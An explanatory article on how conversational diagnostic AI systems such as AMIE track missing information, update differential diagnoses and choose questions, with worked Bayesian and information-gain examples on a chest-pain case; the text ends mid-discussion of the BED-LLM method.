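# How Conversational Diagnostic AI Tracks What It Does Not Know, Asks for Evidence and Revises Its Diagnosis

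## What a diagnostic consultation involves and how AI came to conduct one

Conversational diagnostic AI is software that interviews a patient in ordinary language to work out what is wrong. Like a doctor before starting treatment, it asks about the complaint, follows up on the answers, and arrives at a diagnosis or a short list of possible ones. The best-documented example is AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system that Google first described in January 2024. During the conversation, some systems, including later versions of AMIE, keep a written record of what the patient has reported, which relevant facts are still missing, and which diseases remain possible.

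In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford and Pittsburgh built programs that questioned a doctor about a patient and ranked the possible causes. For each disease it was considering, the Pittsburgh program also listed the findings that were still unknown. But a doctor entered the answers, usually after seeing the patient. AMIE talks to the patient directly, so the software has to gather the facts itself.

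### How a doctor reaches a diagnosis

A consultation begins with the complaint, the problem that made the patient come. The doctor then takes a history, asking when the problem began, what it feels like, and about earlier illnesses, medicines, illness in the family and how the patient lives. The doctor thinks of a few possible explanations almost at once. Doctors call the ranked list of diseases that could explain the patient's condition the differential diagnosis, or differential, and the disease at the top at any moment is the leading diagnosis. Many of the later questions help the doctor work out which disease on the list is most likely.

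Examination and tests follow, or come in between. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), by an expert committee of the US National Academies, describes a cycle in which the clinician gathers information, interprets it, forms a working diagnosis, and repeats these steps if the information is insufficient. Once the list is down to one or two diseases, the clinician checks whether the leading diagnosis accounts for all the symptoms and fits the patient's risk factors, and whether the patient could have two diseases. The response to treatment also informs the diagnosis, but the committee warns against relying on it too heavily, since some patients with the right diagnosis fail to improve and some with the wrong one get better anyway.

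The cycle can end before the diagnosis is certain. The committee adopts the physician Jerome Kassirer's view that certainty is unattainable and that the task is to reduce doubt enough to choose the treatment well. Further testing also carries risks, since an invasive test can injure the patient and a false alarm can lead to a series of more tests.

Older studies suggest that doctors can make many diagnoses from conversation alone. In *Relative Contributions of History-taking, Physical Examination, and Laboratory Investigation to Diagnosis*, Hampton, Harrison and colleagues (1975) had physicians record a diagnosis after reading the referral letter, again after taking the history, and again after the examination. The history accounted for 82.5% of diagnoses among their 80 patients, and examination and laboratory work for 8.75% each, according to the summary by Benseñor (2003) in *Do you believe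 in the power of clinical examination?*. Benseñor also cites a British study of 630 patients in which the history's share was 56%, and an American study from 1992 in which it was 76%. These estimates vary widely, and all three studies predate much of today's scanning and laboratory testing.

*The contribution of different components of the clinical encounter* (1988) is a smaller study, covering 119 primary care visits. In 78% of them, the physician thought of the correct disease from the complaint alone, and in another 16% after taking the history. Examination and urgent laboratory tests rarely brought the correct disease to mind and were more useful for ruling out wrong ones. So in ordinary practice, the correct disease tends to be among the candidates early, and much of the remaining effort goes into distinguishing it from the others.

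### Bayes' rule and a patient with chest pain

Probability theory gives the revision of a differential an exact form. Suppose the doctor holds a belief, meaning a set of probabilities over the candidate diseases given what the patient has said so far. Write $P(D_i)$ for the probability of disease $D_i$ before a question, and $P(a \mid D_i)$ for the chance that a patient with that disease would give the answer $a$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability after the answer:

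$$P(D_i \mid a) = \frac{P(a \mid D_i)\,P(D_i)}{\sum_j P(a \mid D_j)\,P(D_j)}$$

In words: multiply each disease's old probability by how well it predicted the answer, then rescale so that the results add up to one.

For a patient with chest pain, the differential is acid reflux, a chest wall strain, or acute coronary syndrome, an emergency in which the heart muscle suddenly gets too little blood. The doctor asks whether the pain comes on with effort and eases with rest. The figures below are invented for illustration.

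| Disease | Belief before | Chance of a yes | Product | Belief after a yes | Belief after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.675 |
| Chest-wall strain | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Acute coronary syndrome | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.025 |

The products add up to 0.20, which is the overall chance of a yes, and dividing each by 0.20 gives the new probabilities. A yes moves the heart emergency from the least likely diagnosis to the most likely, although it is still more likely than not that the patient has something else. Four times in five the answer will be no, and the probability of the emergency then drops to one in forty. The probability of a strain stays at 0.30 either way, because patients with a strain say yes exactly as often as patients overall, so a doctor who wants to know about strain needs to ask a different question. Entropy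 is a measure of uncertainty that lets us compare questions by how much uncertainty they are likely to remove.

The arithmetic assumes that the patient has exactly one of the listed diseases, so it can never raise the probability of a disease that nobody has listed. It also needs numbers that doctors seldom have. The National Academies point out that a clinician's own patients may not resemble the population behind the published figures. They also describe errors in weighing the starting probability. Some clinicians have given it too little weight by taking a false positive HIV screening test in a low-risk patient as proof of infection. In the other example, which resembles the case above, a clinician gives it too much weight and settles on acid reflux because it is common, but the patient is having a heart attack.

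### Programs with hand-written knowledge

MYCIN, the Stanford program, identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics. Its medical knowledge consisted of about 500 rules that experts and programmers had written by hand, as van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes. One rule is, roughly, that if the organism is rod-shaped, grows without oxygen and is negative on the Gram stain (a standard laboratory dye test), there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. These strengths, called certainty factors, ran from −1 to 1 and were only loosely related to probabilities.

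MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it fetched every rule that could conclude something about identity and checked each rule's conditions. If a condition was unknown, it looked for other rules that might supply the fact, and if none could, it prompted the doctor for it. If the doctor answered that they did not know, MYCIN dropped that rule and went on. The doctor could also type WHY to see the rule that MYCIN was trying to apply. This explanation was guaranteed to be accurate because that same rule had triggered the question.

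INTERNIST-I, from the University of Pittsburgh, took on nearly the whole of internal medicine. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, report over 500 disease profiles and some 3,550 possible findings, the product of 15 person-years of work. For each disease that might explain something about the patient, the program kept four lists:

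- findings that the patient had and the disease explained;
- findings that the disease should produce but the patient lacked;
- findings that the patient had and the disease did not explain;
- findings typical of the disease about which the program had no information.

INTERNIST-I scored each disease by adding points for the explained findings and subtracting points for the absent and unexplained ones. It drew its questions from the list of unknowns, and the scores determined what kind of question came next. When five or more diseases were within 45 points of the leader, it asked about findings that nearly every patient with those diseases has, so that a few negative answers would narrow the list. When two to four were that close, it asked the questions that would spread their scores most. When the runner-up was 46 to 89 points behind, it asked about findings specific to the leader. It reached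 a conclusion when the lead was 90 points, which the designers set just above the 80 points for a finding that proves a disease on its own. It asked about the history before physical signs, and physical signs before laboratory results.

Miller and colleagues reviewed 42 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969 and tested the program on 19, excluding those with a major diagnosis missing from the knowledge base. The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses. INTERNIST-I got 25 of them, including those it ranked first but did not conclude, while the hospital's clinicians got 28 and the experts who discussed the cases in print got 35. The program's result was respectable, but its designers judged it too unreliable for clinical use, for reasons that are still relevant. It did not account for the order in which symptoms appeared. It could not withdraw a diagnosis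 it had concluded, even when contrary evidence emerged. It also counted related findings twice. A raised level of one form of bilirubin (a bile pigment) in the blood usually leads to bilirubin in the urine, yet the program added the full weight of each finding to any disease that explained both. Bayes' rule leads to the same double counting if one multiplies in a second answer that mostly repeats the first.

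Later programs of this family still needed a clinician to describe the patient in terms the program could use. *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* evaluated QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-I, and three other programs. Ten expert clinicians wrote 105 summaries of real cases, and the testers entered them using the vocabulary that each program's developer had supplied.

Symptom checkers are websites and apps that ask members of the public about their complaints, without a doctor entering the answers. In the classic design, a fixed tree of prepared questions, each answer determines the next question, and patients can usually answer only by choosing from a menu. According to Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, most earlier work on AI consultations dealt with symptom checkers and stopped short of full natural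 dialogue.

### Language models and the complete written case

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, which lets it write answers to questions. The prompt is the text, including any instructions, that a user or developer gives the model to work from. Using a language model for diagnosis doesn't require anyone to write disease profiles by hand or describe the patient in a special vocabulary.

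Researchers first tested these models on medical problems that provide all the information at the start, such as exam questions and published case reports. The usual measure is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct disease is among the first k entries of the differential. Karthikesalingam and Natarajan (2024) report in *AMIE* that an early version of the system reached a top-10 accuracy of 59.1% on 303 difficult cases, against 33.6% for clinicians working without aids. The cases came from the same journal series that had supplied the test for INTERNIST-I. They were chosen to be rare and puzzling, so the results are weak evidence of performance in everyday general practice. The results do show that by early 2024 a language model, given a complete case, could produce a better list than generalist doctors did.

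### The first AMIE consultations

In the same month, *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, a preprint by Tu, Palepu and colleagues (2024), introduced the version of AMIE that could hold a consultation. The developers started from PaLM 2, a Google language model, and trained it further on medical questions, record summaries and about 89,000 transcripts of real consultations. Transcripts cover too few diseases, so the developers also had the model generate practice conversations. They did this with agents, which are language models that a program runs in a set role over several steps. AMIE played every role. As the simulated patient, it had a prompt containing a written case and an instruction to answer honestly. As the doctor, it had no information about the case in advance and could ask at most two questions at a time. A moderator agent decided when the conversation was over, and a critic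 agent, which had the correct diagnosis, gave the doctor feedback before the doctor tried again. Each round of training added 11,686 such dialogues on 5,230 conditions.

In a live consultation, AMIE ran the model three times before each reply. The first run summarized the patient's symptoms and background, gave a current differential diagnosis, listed the missing information, and estimated confidence and urgency. The second used that analysis to draft a reply that asked further questions or, if confidence was high enough, presented the differential. The third corrected the draft for factual errors, repetition and tone.

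The test was an Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), in which trained actors play patients and examiners score the consultation. In the version published in *Nature*, actors in Canada and India played 159 scenarios by text chat, each once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care physicians, in random order and without being told which was which. Three specialists then judged the results of each case. AMIE's top-k accuracy was higher at every k from 1 to 10, and it scored better on 30 of the specialists' 32 criteria and 25 of the actors' 26. (In the preprint, which used 149 scenarios, it scored better on 28 and 24.) AMIE always listed ten diseases, while the physicians listed about five on average. This difference helps AMIE at the higher values of k but cannot explain its lead at k = 1.

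Tu and colleagues then tested whether AMIE's lead came from gathering information or from interpreting it. They had AMIE draw up differentials from the transcripts of the physicians' consultations and scored the lists with an auto-rater, a language model that scores output against set criteria. AMIE did about as well with the physicians' transcripts as with its own, and both sets of lists scored higher than the physicians'. When the team cut the conversations short, the first ten turns usually held enough information for an accurate differential, whether AMIE or a physician had asked the questions. AMIE was therefore about as good as the physicians at drawing out information and better at interpreting it.

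The setting favoured AMIE in some ways. The physicians had only two practice sessions with an unfamiliar chat window, and could neither see nor hear the patient. Only ten scenarios mainly involved patients with no new disease of concern, although much of primary care consists of ruling disease out. In separate trials with simulated patients, accuracy fell when the patient had poor English. Google later extended this text-only system to handle images and documents, and then tested it in a clinic.

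Its strength in interpretation matches the results on published cases, where whoever wrote up the case has already selected the findings that matter. A write-up of the chest-pain patient would mention early on that the pain comes with effort and eases with rest. In a consultation, the patient may say only that their chest hurts, and if nobody asks about effort, reflux stays at the top of the list at 0.60. Even a model that would rank the diseases correctly from the full write-up must first recognize that this fact is missing and then ask for it.

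## What the agent records during the consultation

The version of AMIE that reads images and documents keeps a written list of the facts it still lacks. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a state-aware framework, a program around a language model that stores the model's intermediate outputs and uses them to decide the next step of the conversation. These stored outputs are the agent's internal state. The language model is Gemini 2.0 Flash, a small general-purpose Google model with no added medical training. A later version of the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 under the same title.

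The 2024 version of AMIE wrote a short analysis before each reply. The newer version keeps a record throughout the consultation and updates it as the patient talks. Saab and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated prompt alone might achieve much of this, but they expected a separate record to give them more control over the conversation and make tracking uncertainty more reliable.

### The patient profile and the hidden differential

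The main part of the state is a patient profile, which starts nearly empty. The table lists its fields, with invented entries for the patient with chest pain.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Chief complaint | Chest pain |
| History of the present illness | Burning pain behind the breastbone for three weeks, several times a week |
| Demographics | 58, male |
| Symptoms present | Chest pain, belching |
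| Symptoms denied | Fever, cough |
| Past medical, family, social and travel history | Father had a heart attack at 60; patient smokes |
| Medications | Antacid tablets |
| Knowledge gaps, most important first | Whether effort brings on the pain; whether it spreads to the arm or jaw; whether a heart tracing exists |

The history is free text, so it can also include other relevant details, such as the order in which symptoms appeared. INTERNIST-I could not take that order into account.

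A knowledge gap is a missing piece of information that the agent has listed as relevant to the diagnosis. INTERNIST-I derived its list of unknown findings mechanically from its disease profiles. In AMIE the language model writes the list, and the entries in the published examples are uneven. In a consultation about an itchy rash, one gap is the lack of pictures from the patient, which the agent can fill with a single request. Another is the unknown cause of the rash, which only restates the purpose of the consultation. In a consultation about tiredness, the gaps include the patient's constipation and her weight gain of 4 kg, although she had already reported both.

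AMIE keeps its differential separate from the profile and starts it only after some initial exchange. The developers can set how often the model revises it, and the patient doesn't see it during history taking. Clinicians who gave feedback on such systems preferred thorough questioning even when the model reached the right conclusion quickly, because they wanted to avoid premature assessments. In the published examples, the differential is a ranked list with labels such as "suspected" and "probable" rather than numerical probabilities, so Bayes' rule can't be used to update it.

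### One turn of the loop

The consultation about the rash shows how a turn works. The patient, played by an actor, writes that the spots are small, red and raised and seem to form a line. The itching gets worse at night, and her husband has begun to itch too. AMIE then takes four steps:

1. The program adds her message to the dialogue history, and the model updates the profile. The summary now has the spots spreading from her hands to her waist.
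2. If an update is due, the model revises the differential. Scabies, an infestation of the skin by mites, comes first and has the label "suspected". Lice and contact dermatitis follow.
3. A decision module, which is a further query to Gemini 2.0 Flash, considers the dialogue and the differential and judges whether there is enough information to present a diagnosis.
4. If there isn't, the model writes a question aimed at the gaps in the profile and the uncertainty in the differential. Here it asks for pictures of her hands and waist, and whether she has tried any creams.

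After the patient sends a photograph and mentions that ice packs help, AMIE updates its state to mark the missing pictures as a resolved gap and scabies as "probable". It then asks whether her husband has a similar rash and whether either of them has travelled. Only the questions appear in the chat window. The model decides whether to continue and what to ask without using a formula, whereas some other systems calculate the value of each possible question.

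### From three phases to five

The loop repeats during history taking, the first of three phases, until the decision module determines that the information is sufficient. In the second phase, diagnosis and management, AMIE first validates its list of diseases by asking focused questions to find evidence for or against them, and a decision module determines when the list is ready to present. AMIE then gives the patient a ranked differential of five to ten conditions with the evidence for each, followed by a plan for tests or treatment. In the third phase, follow-up, AMIE answers remaining questions. After the conversation, it uses the full dialogue and the final state to fill in a structured form for clinicians.

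Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, adapted AMIE for real patients who were about to see a clinician at a Boston primary care practice. This version has five phases: intake, history taking, diagnostic validation, delivery of the assessment, and wrap-up. The main changes are that intake, which covers the complaint and basic demographics, is now separate from history taking, and validation is its own phase. The state now also includes a draft management plan. AMIE presents its diagnoses as possibilities for the patient to discuss at the appointment.

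Saab and colleagues acknowledge that fixed phases can make their system too rigid when a patient mentions something critical, such as an allergy, after AMIE has delivered the plan. The clinic version partly fixes this by allowing AMIE to revise its assessment during wrap-up in certain cases.

### Other ways to hold the state

The simplest alternative is to keep no separate record. Before each reply, the model receives the whole conversation and works out again what the patient has reported, denied and left open. The patient's exact words remain available, including the hedge in an answer such as "maybe a bit, on the stairs".

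Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *MIND* that, in psychiatric interviews, this arrangement causes the model to assert things it cannot trace to anything the patient reported, and its questions to become generic or repetitive. The conversation also grows with every turn, while a record with fixed fields stays roughly the same size. Their system, also called MIND, has separate fields for the evidence from the patient, the diagnostic criteria still to check, and the diagnoses still under consideration. It also stores relevant reference notes, each with a reliability score.

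*MedKGI* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) combines a short record with a medical knowledge graph, a network that links diseases to their symptoms. The record has fixed fields for the complaint, the symptoms and recent examinations. At each turn, a language model updates the record from the patient's latest message. It adds or revises only what the message confirms and keeps everything that the message does not contradict. A separate prompt sorts the symptoms in the message into affirmed and denied.

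The model also proposes a differential, and the program looks up each disease in the graph, first by exact name, then by near-identical spelling, then by similarity of meaning. The symptoms linked to those diseases become the possible questions. This ties the questioning to established medical knowledge, but the program can ask only about what the graph contains. The graph has 17,080 diseases and 11,072 links between a disease and a symptom, so at least 6,000 diseases have no linked symptom.

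InfoGatherer, the system in *INFOGATHERER* (2026), holds its state as an evidential network, a graph it builds from medical textbooks with the possible diagnoses at the top and observable facts, such as fever, further down. Each fact is a node with a set of possible values. The system distributes a total weight of one over these values, and it can assign some of that weight to a group of values without dividing it among them. For a yes-or-no question, weight on "yes or no" means that the evidence does not settle the answer. Ordinary probabilities cannot express this, since 50% for yes and 50% for no could mean either good evidence of an even chance or no evidence.

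Suppose the patient with chest pain first answers that effort might bring on the pain. The program could put 0.4 on yes and leave 0.6 uncommitted. Later the patient says probably not, which the program represents as 0.7 on no and 0.3 uncommitted. (The figures are again invented.) To combine the answers, it multiplies the weights in pairs. The product of yes and no, 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, is a contradiction, and the program moves it to the uncommitted part:

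$$
\begin{aligned}
m(\text{yes}) &= 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.12\\
m(\text{no}) &= 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42\\
m(\text{yes or no}) &= 0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.28 = 0.46
\end{aligned}
$$

The uncommitted weight is now 0.46, compared with 0.30 for the second answer alone. The contradiction has increased the program's uncertainty, which is reasonable when a patient has changed their story.

This richer state improved accuracy only modestly in tests on medical exam questions. With the model gpt-5-nano, InfoGatherer found the right answer in 69.3% of cases, compared with 67.5% for a variant that used ordinary probabilities. With Qwen3 32B, the figures were 68.1% and 64.2%. The exam supplied the possible answers in advance, and some were not diagnoses but, for example, the normal pressures in a chamber of the heart. In an open consultation, the network, like Bayes' rule, would fail to account for diseases missing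 from its list.

### Not asked, denied and unknown

A record may not mention pain on effort for several reasons, and each calls for a different response. If the agent has not asked, it should ask. If the patient has denied it, that counts against a heart problem. If the patient doesn't know, perhaps because they rarely exert themselves, asking again won't help and the agent needs another source, such as a test. The systems differ in how well they distinguish these cases.

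| State | Not asked | Asked and denied | Patient does not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history only | No trace; the model must notice the absence | In the patient's words | In the patient's words |
| AMIE's profile | In the gap list, if the model thought of it | In the field for denied symptoms | Free text only, with no field of its own |
| MedKGI's record | No entry | In the list of denied symptoms | No entry |
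| InfoGatherer's network | Node still open for questioning | All weight on "no" | All weight on "yes or no" |
| MIND's record | "Not mentioned" | Among the reported evidence | "Unclear" |

MedKGI cannot distinguish a question it never asked from one the patient could not answer. The simulation that Wang and colleagues used for testing also turns missing test results into negative findings, because it returns "normal readings" when the agent orders a test whose result is not in the written case.

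Real patients may also respond to a question by talking about something else. *Accounting for Irregular State Transitions through Belief Estimation in Online Medical Consultation* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 collections of medical dialogues. In real online consultations, patients volunteered unrequested facts in 32% of their turns and raised a new concern in 18%, compared with 15% and 8% in simulated online consultations. An agent that crosses off each question as soon as it asks it would lose track of the unanswered ones, and this would happen less often in simulation than in practice.

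### AMIE with and without the framework

To test whether the state-aware framework helps, Saab and colleagues ran Gemini 2.0 Flash on simulated patients, both as the full system and with only instructions for the medical domain. The second version had no phases and no questioning driven by uncertainty. An auto-rater given the correct diagnosis scored both.

| Cases | Top-1 accuracy without → with | Information gathering (1–5) without → with | Dialogues with a hallucination, without → with |
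|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical documents | 0.89 → 0.98 | 4.00 → 4.17 | 0% → 4% |
| Skin photographs, PAD-UFES-20 dataset | 0.75 → 0.84 | 4.00 → 4.05 | 0% → 0% |
| Skin photographs, SCIN dataset | 0.49 → 0.54 | 3.99 → 4.02 | 1% → 1% |
| Heart tracings, PTB-XL dataset | 0.20 → 0.28 | 4.00 → 4.03 | 0% → 1% |

Accuracy rose by five to nine percentage points on all four datasets. Even with the framework, the leading diagnosis was wrong in 72% of the heart tracing cases, so careful record-keeping does not make up for a poor reading of the evidence. Hallucinations, in which AMIE stated something without basis, such as a detail the patient never gave, became slightly more common on two datasets. The increase was greatest on clinical documents, where the gain in accuracy was also among the largest.

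The scores for information gathering surprisingly hardly moved, even though the framework was supposed to improve the questions. That score also covers manner, such as listening and asking open-ended questions, so it may not show whether AMIE asked the one question that mattered. The gain may also have come from something other than better questions. The framework adds a profile, a running differential, decision modules and a validation phase all at once, and it runs the model several times per turn, so the comparison cannot separate the value of the written record from the value of extra computation.

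Gemini 2.0 Flash also both wrote the simulated scenarios and scored the results. For the heart tracings, the dataset's only patient details were age and sex, so the model invented symptoms and a history to fit the known diagnosis. These invented patients may fit the disease patterns the model learned more closely than real patients do. In a check on ratings from the earlier text-only study, the auto-rater agreed with a specialist's ranking of the dialogues about as well as a second specialist did. This gives some support to the scoring, but it doesn't show that the patients were realistic.

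Two other groups removed only the record from their systems. Without it, MedKGI's accuracy on one set of simulated cases fell from 69.8% to 57.6%, and the average consultation lengthened from 9.1 rounds to 12.1. However, MedKGI normally gives its model only the three latest turns along with the record. If the reduced version also saw just three turns, much of the drop reflects forgotten answers, and a model with the full conversation might have done better. *Beyond the Individual* (2026) introduces Aegle, a team of cooperating agents that takes a patient's history. Of the parts its developers removed, removing the structured state caused the largest loss on both of their datasets, especially in scores for clinical reasoning and for the written notes, and made the dialogues much longer. The evidence that a record helps is fairly consistent, though all of these tests took place in simulation.

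### Whether newer models still need it

Gemini 2.0 Flash answered without the long internal reasoning that later models do before replying. A model that reasons at length might track symptoms and gaps without a separate program. Brodeur and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro with this reasoning switched on and chose to keep the internal state for the clinic version, but they did not compare versions with and without it.

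In *AMIE gains vision*, Saab and Freyberg (2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with 2.0 Flash inside the framework. The newer model raised top-3 accuracy from 0.59 to 0.65, while the information-gathering score stayed at 0.81. A better model therefore improves a system that has the framework, but this comparison does not show whether the newer model would do equally well without the framework.

Li and colleagues (2026) also used matched comparisons to test whether a well-formatted prompt alone could produce MIND's gains. In one variant, the model had the same fields in its prompt, but the rest of the system did not use them. Formatting alone did not account for the improvement, which they attribute to sharing one record among all of MIND's parts: the one that chooses questions, the one that scores them during training, and the one that intervenes when the questioning goes off course. Their best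 version used a small model with 8 billion parameters, so the finding may not carry over to the largest models.

In November 2026, Lu and colleagues published the closest thing to a test on frontier models. They gave a range of models and medical agents the correct state of the consultation, meaning its current focus and the information that focus requires. Every one then wrote better replies, with an average gain of 5.58 points on BERTScore, which measures how close a text is in meaning to a reference text. So even strong models had not fully worked out the state from the conversation. But a deployed system would have to infer the state and would sometimes get it wrong, and BERTScore does not measure whether a diagnosis is correct. Newer models probably still gain something from an explicit record, but how much it adds to their diagnostic accuracy is unknown.

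### How a wrong entry spreads

A record also creates a new risk, because the model can write down something false and then rely on it. Suppose the patient with chest pain writes, "Not when I'm sitting, but the stairs bring it on", and the model lists pain on effort as a denied symptom. The model then nearly rules out the heart emergency, which the correct answer would have put at the top of the differential. It also drops the question from its list of gaps, because the question seems to be answered. Its later questions focus on acid reflux, and the answers may well fit, because many people have some reflux.

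MedKGI is especially vulnerable to this because the patient's original words drop out of the prompt after three more turns. It also keeps whatever the patient does not contradict, so the mistake can persist. AMIE still receives the full dialogue, so its model can recover the true answer if it detects the conflict.

Such errors are not rare. Li and colleagues report that two medically trained annotators checked MIND's record at 100 turns and found 77.4% of the fields fully correct, 14.4% partly correct and the rest, about one in twelve, wrong. These were psychiatric interviews, where patients often describe their symptoms indirectly, and a record of coughs and fevers may be easier to get right.

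In the consultation about tiredness, AMIE's internal state contained an outdated entry. The patient attached her blood results to her first message, but several turns later the state still listed thyroid tests as a gap, with a note that they would be helpful. AMIE then summarized her tiredness, weight gain, sensitivity to cold and mother's thyroid disease, but left out the blood tests, and asked whether she had any questions. She replied that the summary sounded accurate and asked AMIE to go through her lab results. AMIE then discussed them for the first time, pointing out that her thyroid-stimulating hormone level was 10.0, well above the normal range of 0.4 to 4.0, and the gap was marked as resolved in the state.

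The summary gave the patient a chance to mention the missing results, but she called it accurate even though it omitted them. It is easier for patients to correct a false statement they can see than to notice what a summary leaves out. A summary that included symptoms the patient had denied ("you told me that effort does not bring on the pain") would give the patient with chest pain a clear chance to object.

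In the clinic version, AMIE always tells the patient what it has understood and invites corrections before it shares an assessment. Brodeur and colleagues also had a physician watch each conversation live and speak with the patient afterwards to correct any errors or hallucinations. The clinician who then saw the patient received both the transcript and AMIE's summary, and could check a doubtful entry against the patient's own words.

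## How the agent chooses its next question

Once the agent has listed the gaps in its information, it has to decide which one to ask about first. Developers have tried three methods. AMIE prompts a language model to ask about the gaps it has listed. Other systems calculate how much each candidate question is likely to reduce the uncertainty, and ask the one with the best score. In the third, developers train the model beforehand on many practice consultations and reward good questions, so that it doesn't need to do this calculation while the patient waits.

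### Prompting the model to ask about its gaps

AMIE's approach takes little compute, and the question can follow naturally from what the patient has just written. But it does not check whether another question would have been more useful.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, tested this kind of unaided choice on problems for which they knew exactly which facts were missing. In logic puzzles, the models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, almost never mistook an incomplete puzzle for a complete one, but they underestimated how much was missing. With two facts missing, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. No model named exactly the set of facts it needed in more than 40% of puzzles with two missing facts, or 20% with three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little.

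The results suggest that a model can be good at noticing that information is missing but poor at choosing what to ask, though a logic puzzle is very different from a consultation, where a model can draw on what it has learned about diseases. A bad first question did little harm if the second asked for a needed fact. Most models then ended with enough information nearly as often as when their first question had asked for one.

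### Entropy and expected information gain

To calculate the value of a question, the program needs a measure of how uncertain the differential is. The usual choice is entropy, which measures in bits how widely probability is spread over the candidate diseases:

$$H(P) = -\sum_i P(D_i)\,\log_2 P(D_i)$$

Entropy is zero when one disease is certain. It is 1 bit for two equally likely diseases and 1.58 bits for three. For the patient with chest pain, the agent starts with probabilities of 0.60 for acid reflux, 0.30 for a chest wall strain and 0.10 for acute coronary syndrome, which give an entropy of 1.30 bits.

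The expected information gain of a question $q$ is the average fall in entropy it is predicted to bring. For each possible answer $a$, the program works out the new probabilities by Bayes' rule, takes their entropy, and weights it by the chance of that answer:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(P) - \sum_a P(a)\,H(P \mid a)$$

Suppose the agent is choosing between two questions. The first is whether the pain comes on with effort and eases with rest, for which we keep the same invented figures as before. The second is whether pressing on the chest reproduces the pain. For this second question, assume the chance of a yes is 0.10 for reflux, 0.90 for a strain and 0.10 for acute coronary syndrome.

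| Question and answer | Chance of the answer | Reflux | Strain | Acute coronary syndrome | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing: yes | 0.34 | 0.176 | 0.794 | 0.029 | 0.86 |
| Pressing: no | 0.66 | 0.818 | 0.045 | 0.136 | 0.83 |
| Effort: yes | 0.20 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 1.57 |
| Effort: no | 0.80 | 0.675 | 0.300 | 0.025 | 1.04 |

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{EIG}(\text{pressing}) &= 1.30 - (0.34 \times 0.86 + 0.66 \times 0.83) = 0.46\\
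\mathrm{EIG}(\text{effort}) &= 1.30 - (0.20 \times 1.57 + 0.80 \times 1.04) = 0.15
\end{aligned}
$$

The rule therefore picks the question about pressing, which scores three times as high as the question about effort. The pressing question separates strain from reflux very well, and those two diseases hold most of the probability. It helps little in assessing the heart emergency, whose probability would move from 10% to 3% or 14%, depending on the answer. The question about effort would move it to 40% or 2.5%. Worse, a yes to the effort question should cause alarm, but it raises the entropy from 1.30 to 1.57 bits and so lowers that question's score.

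One could reply that the agent can ask about effort next. Whether it does depends on the first answer. If pressing does not reproduce the pain, the gain from the effort question rises to 0.21 bits. If pressing does reproduce it, the gain falls to 0.04 bits, and the question may never reach the top of the list, although about one such patient in 34 has the heart emergency. (This assumes that, for a given disease, the two answers are independent.)

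The objection to entropy is that it treats all diseases alike, so a question can remove a lot of uncertainty while barely changing the probability of a dangerous one. Any measure of harm that replaces entropy has to handle this case better. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection, using reflux and acute coronary syndrome as its example, and its system, CaRDI, chooses questions by expected harm instead.

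### From Uncertainty of Thoughts to BED-LLM

Two systems from 2024 set the pattern for later work with language models. Uncertainty of Thoughts simulates possible future answers and picks the question expected to reduce entropy the most. MediQ first decides whether to ask at all. When the model's confidence is low, it holds back its answer and asks for more information.

Neither MediQ nor Uncertainty of Thoughts gives a reliable benefit with small models. *ProMed* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested both on medical exam questions with part of the patient's information removed. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the MedQA exam set, answering at once was right in 48.3% of cases, compared with 44.8% for MediQ and 36.7% for Uncertainty of Thoughts. With a smaller Qwen model on a Chinese exam set, Uncertainty of Thoughts scored 43.8%, compared with 19.3% for answering at once. Researchers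 still use MediQ's test cases, but they are an imperfect test of questioning. Huang and colleagues report that a 30-billion-parameter model got roughly 60 to 70% of them right from the opening information alone.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, identified a flaw in how Uncertainty of Thoughts and similar methods score a question. It is easiest to see in a second form of the formula, which always gives the same result as the first:

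$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(\text{answer}) - \sum_i P(D_i)\,H(\text{answer} \mid D_i)$$

The first term is how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second is how unpredictable it would still be if the agent knew the disease. For the question about pressing, the terms are 0.925 and 0.469 bits, and the difference is again 0.46. The earlier methods assume that the disease fixes the answer, which makes the second term zero. That assumption gives a badly wrong score for a question such as "Do you often feel tired?" If half of the patients with each disease would say yes, the answer is as unpredictable as a coin toss, so the simplified score is the maximum of 1 bit even though the true gain is zero.

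BED-LLM keeps both terms. At each turn, the language model proposes a varied set of hypotheses, and the program discards those that conflict with earlier answers and treats the rest as equally likely. The model then proposes candidate questions and estimates the chance of each answer under each hypothesis. The program asks the question with the highest gain. The hypotheses come from the model rather than a fixed list, so new ones can appear late in the conversation.

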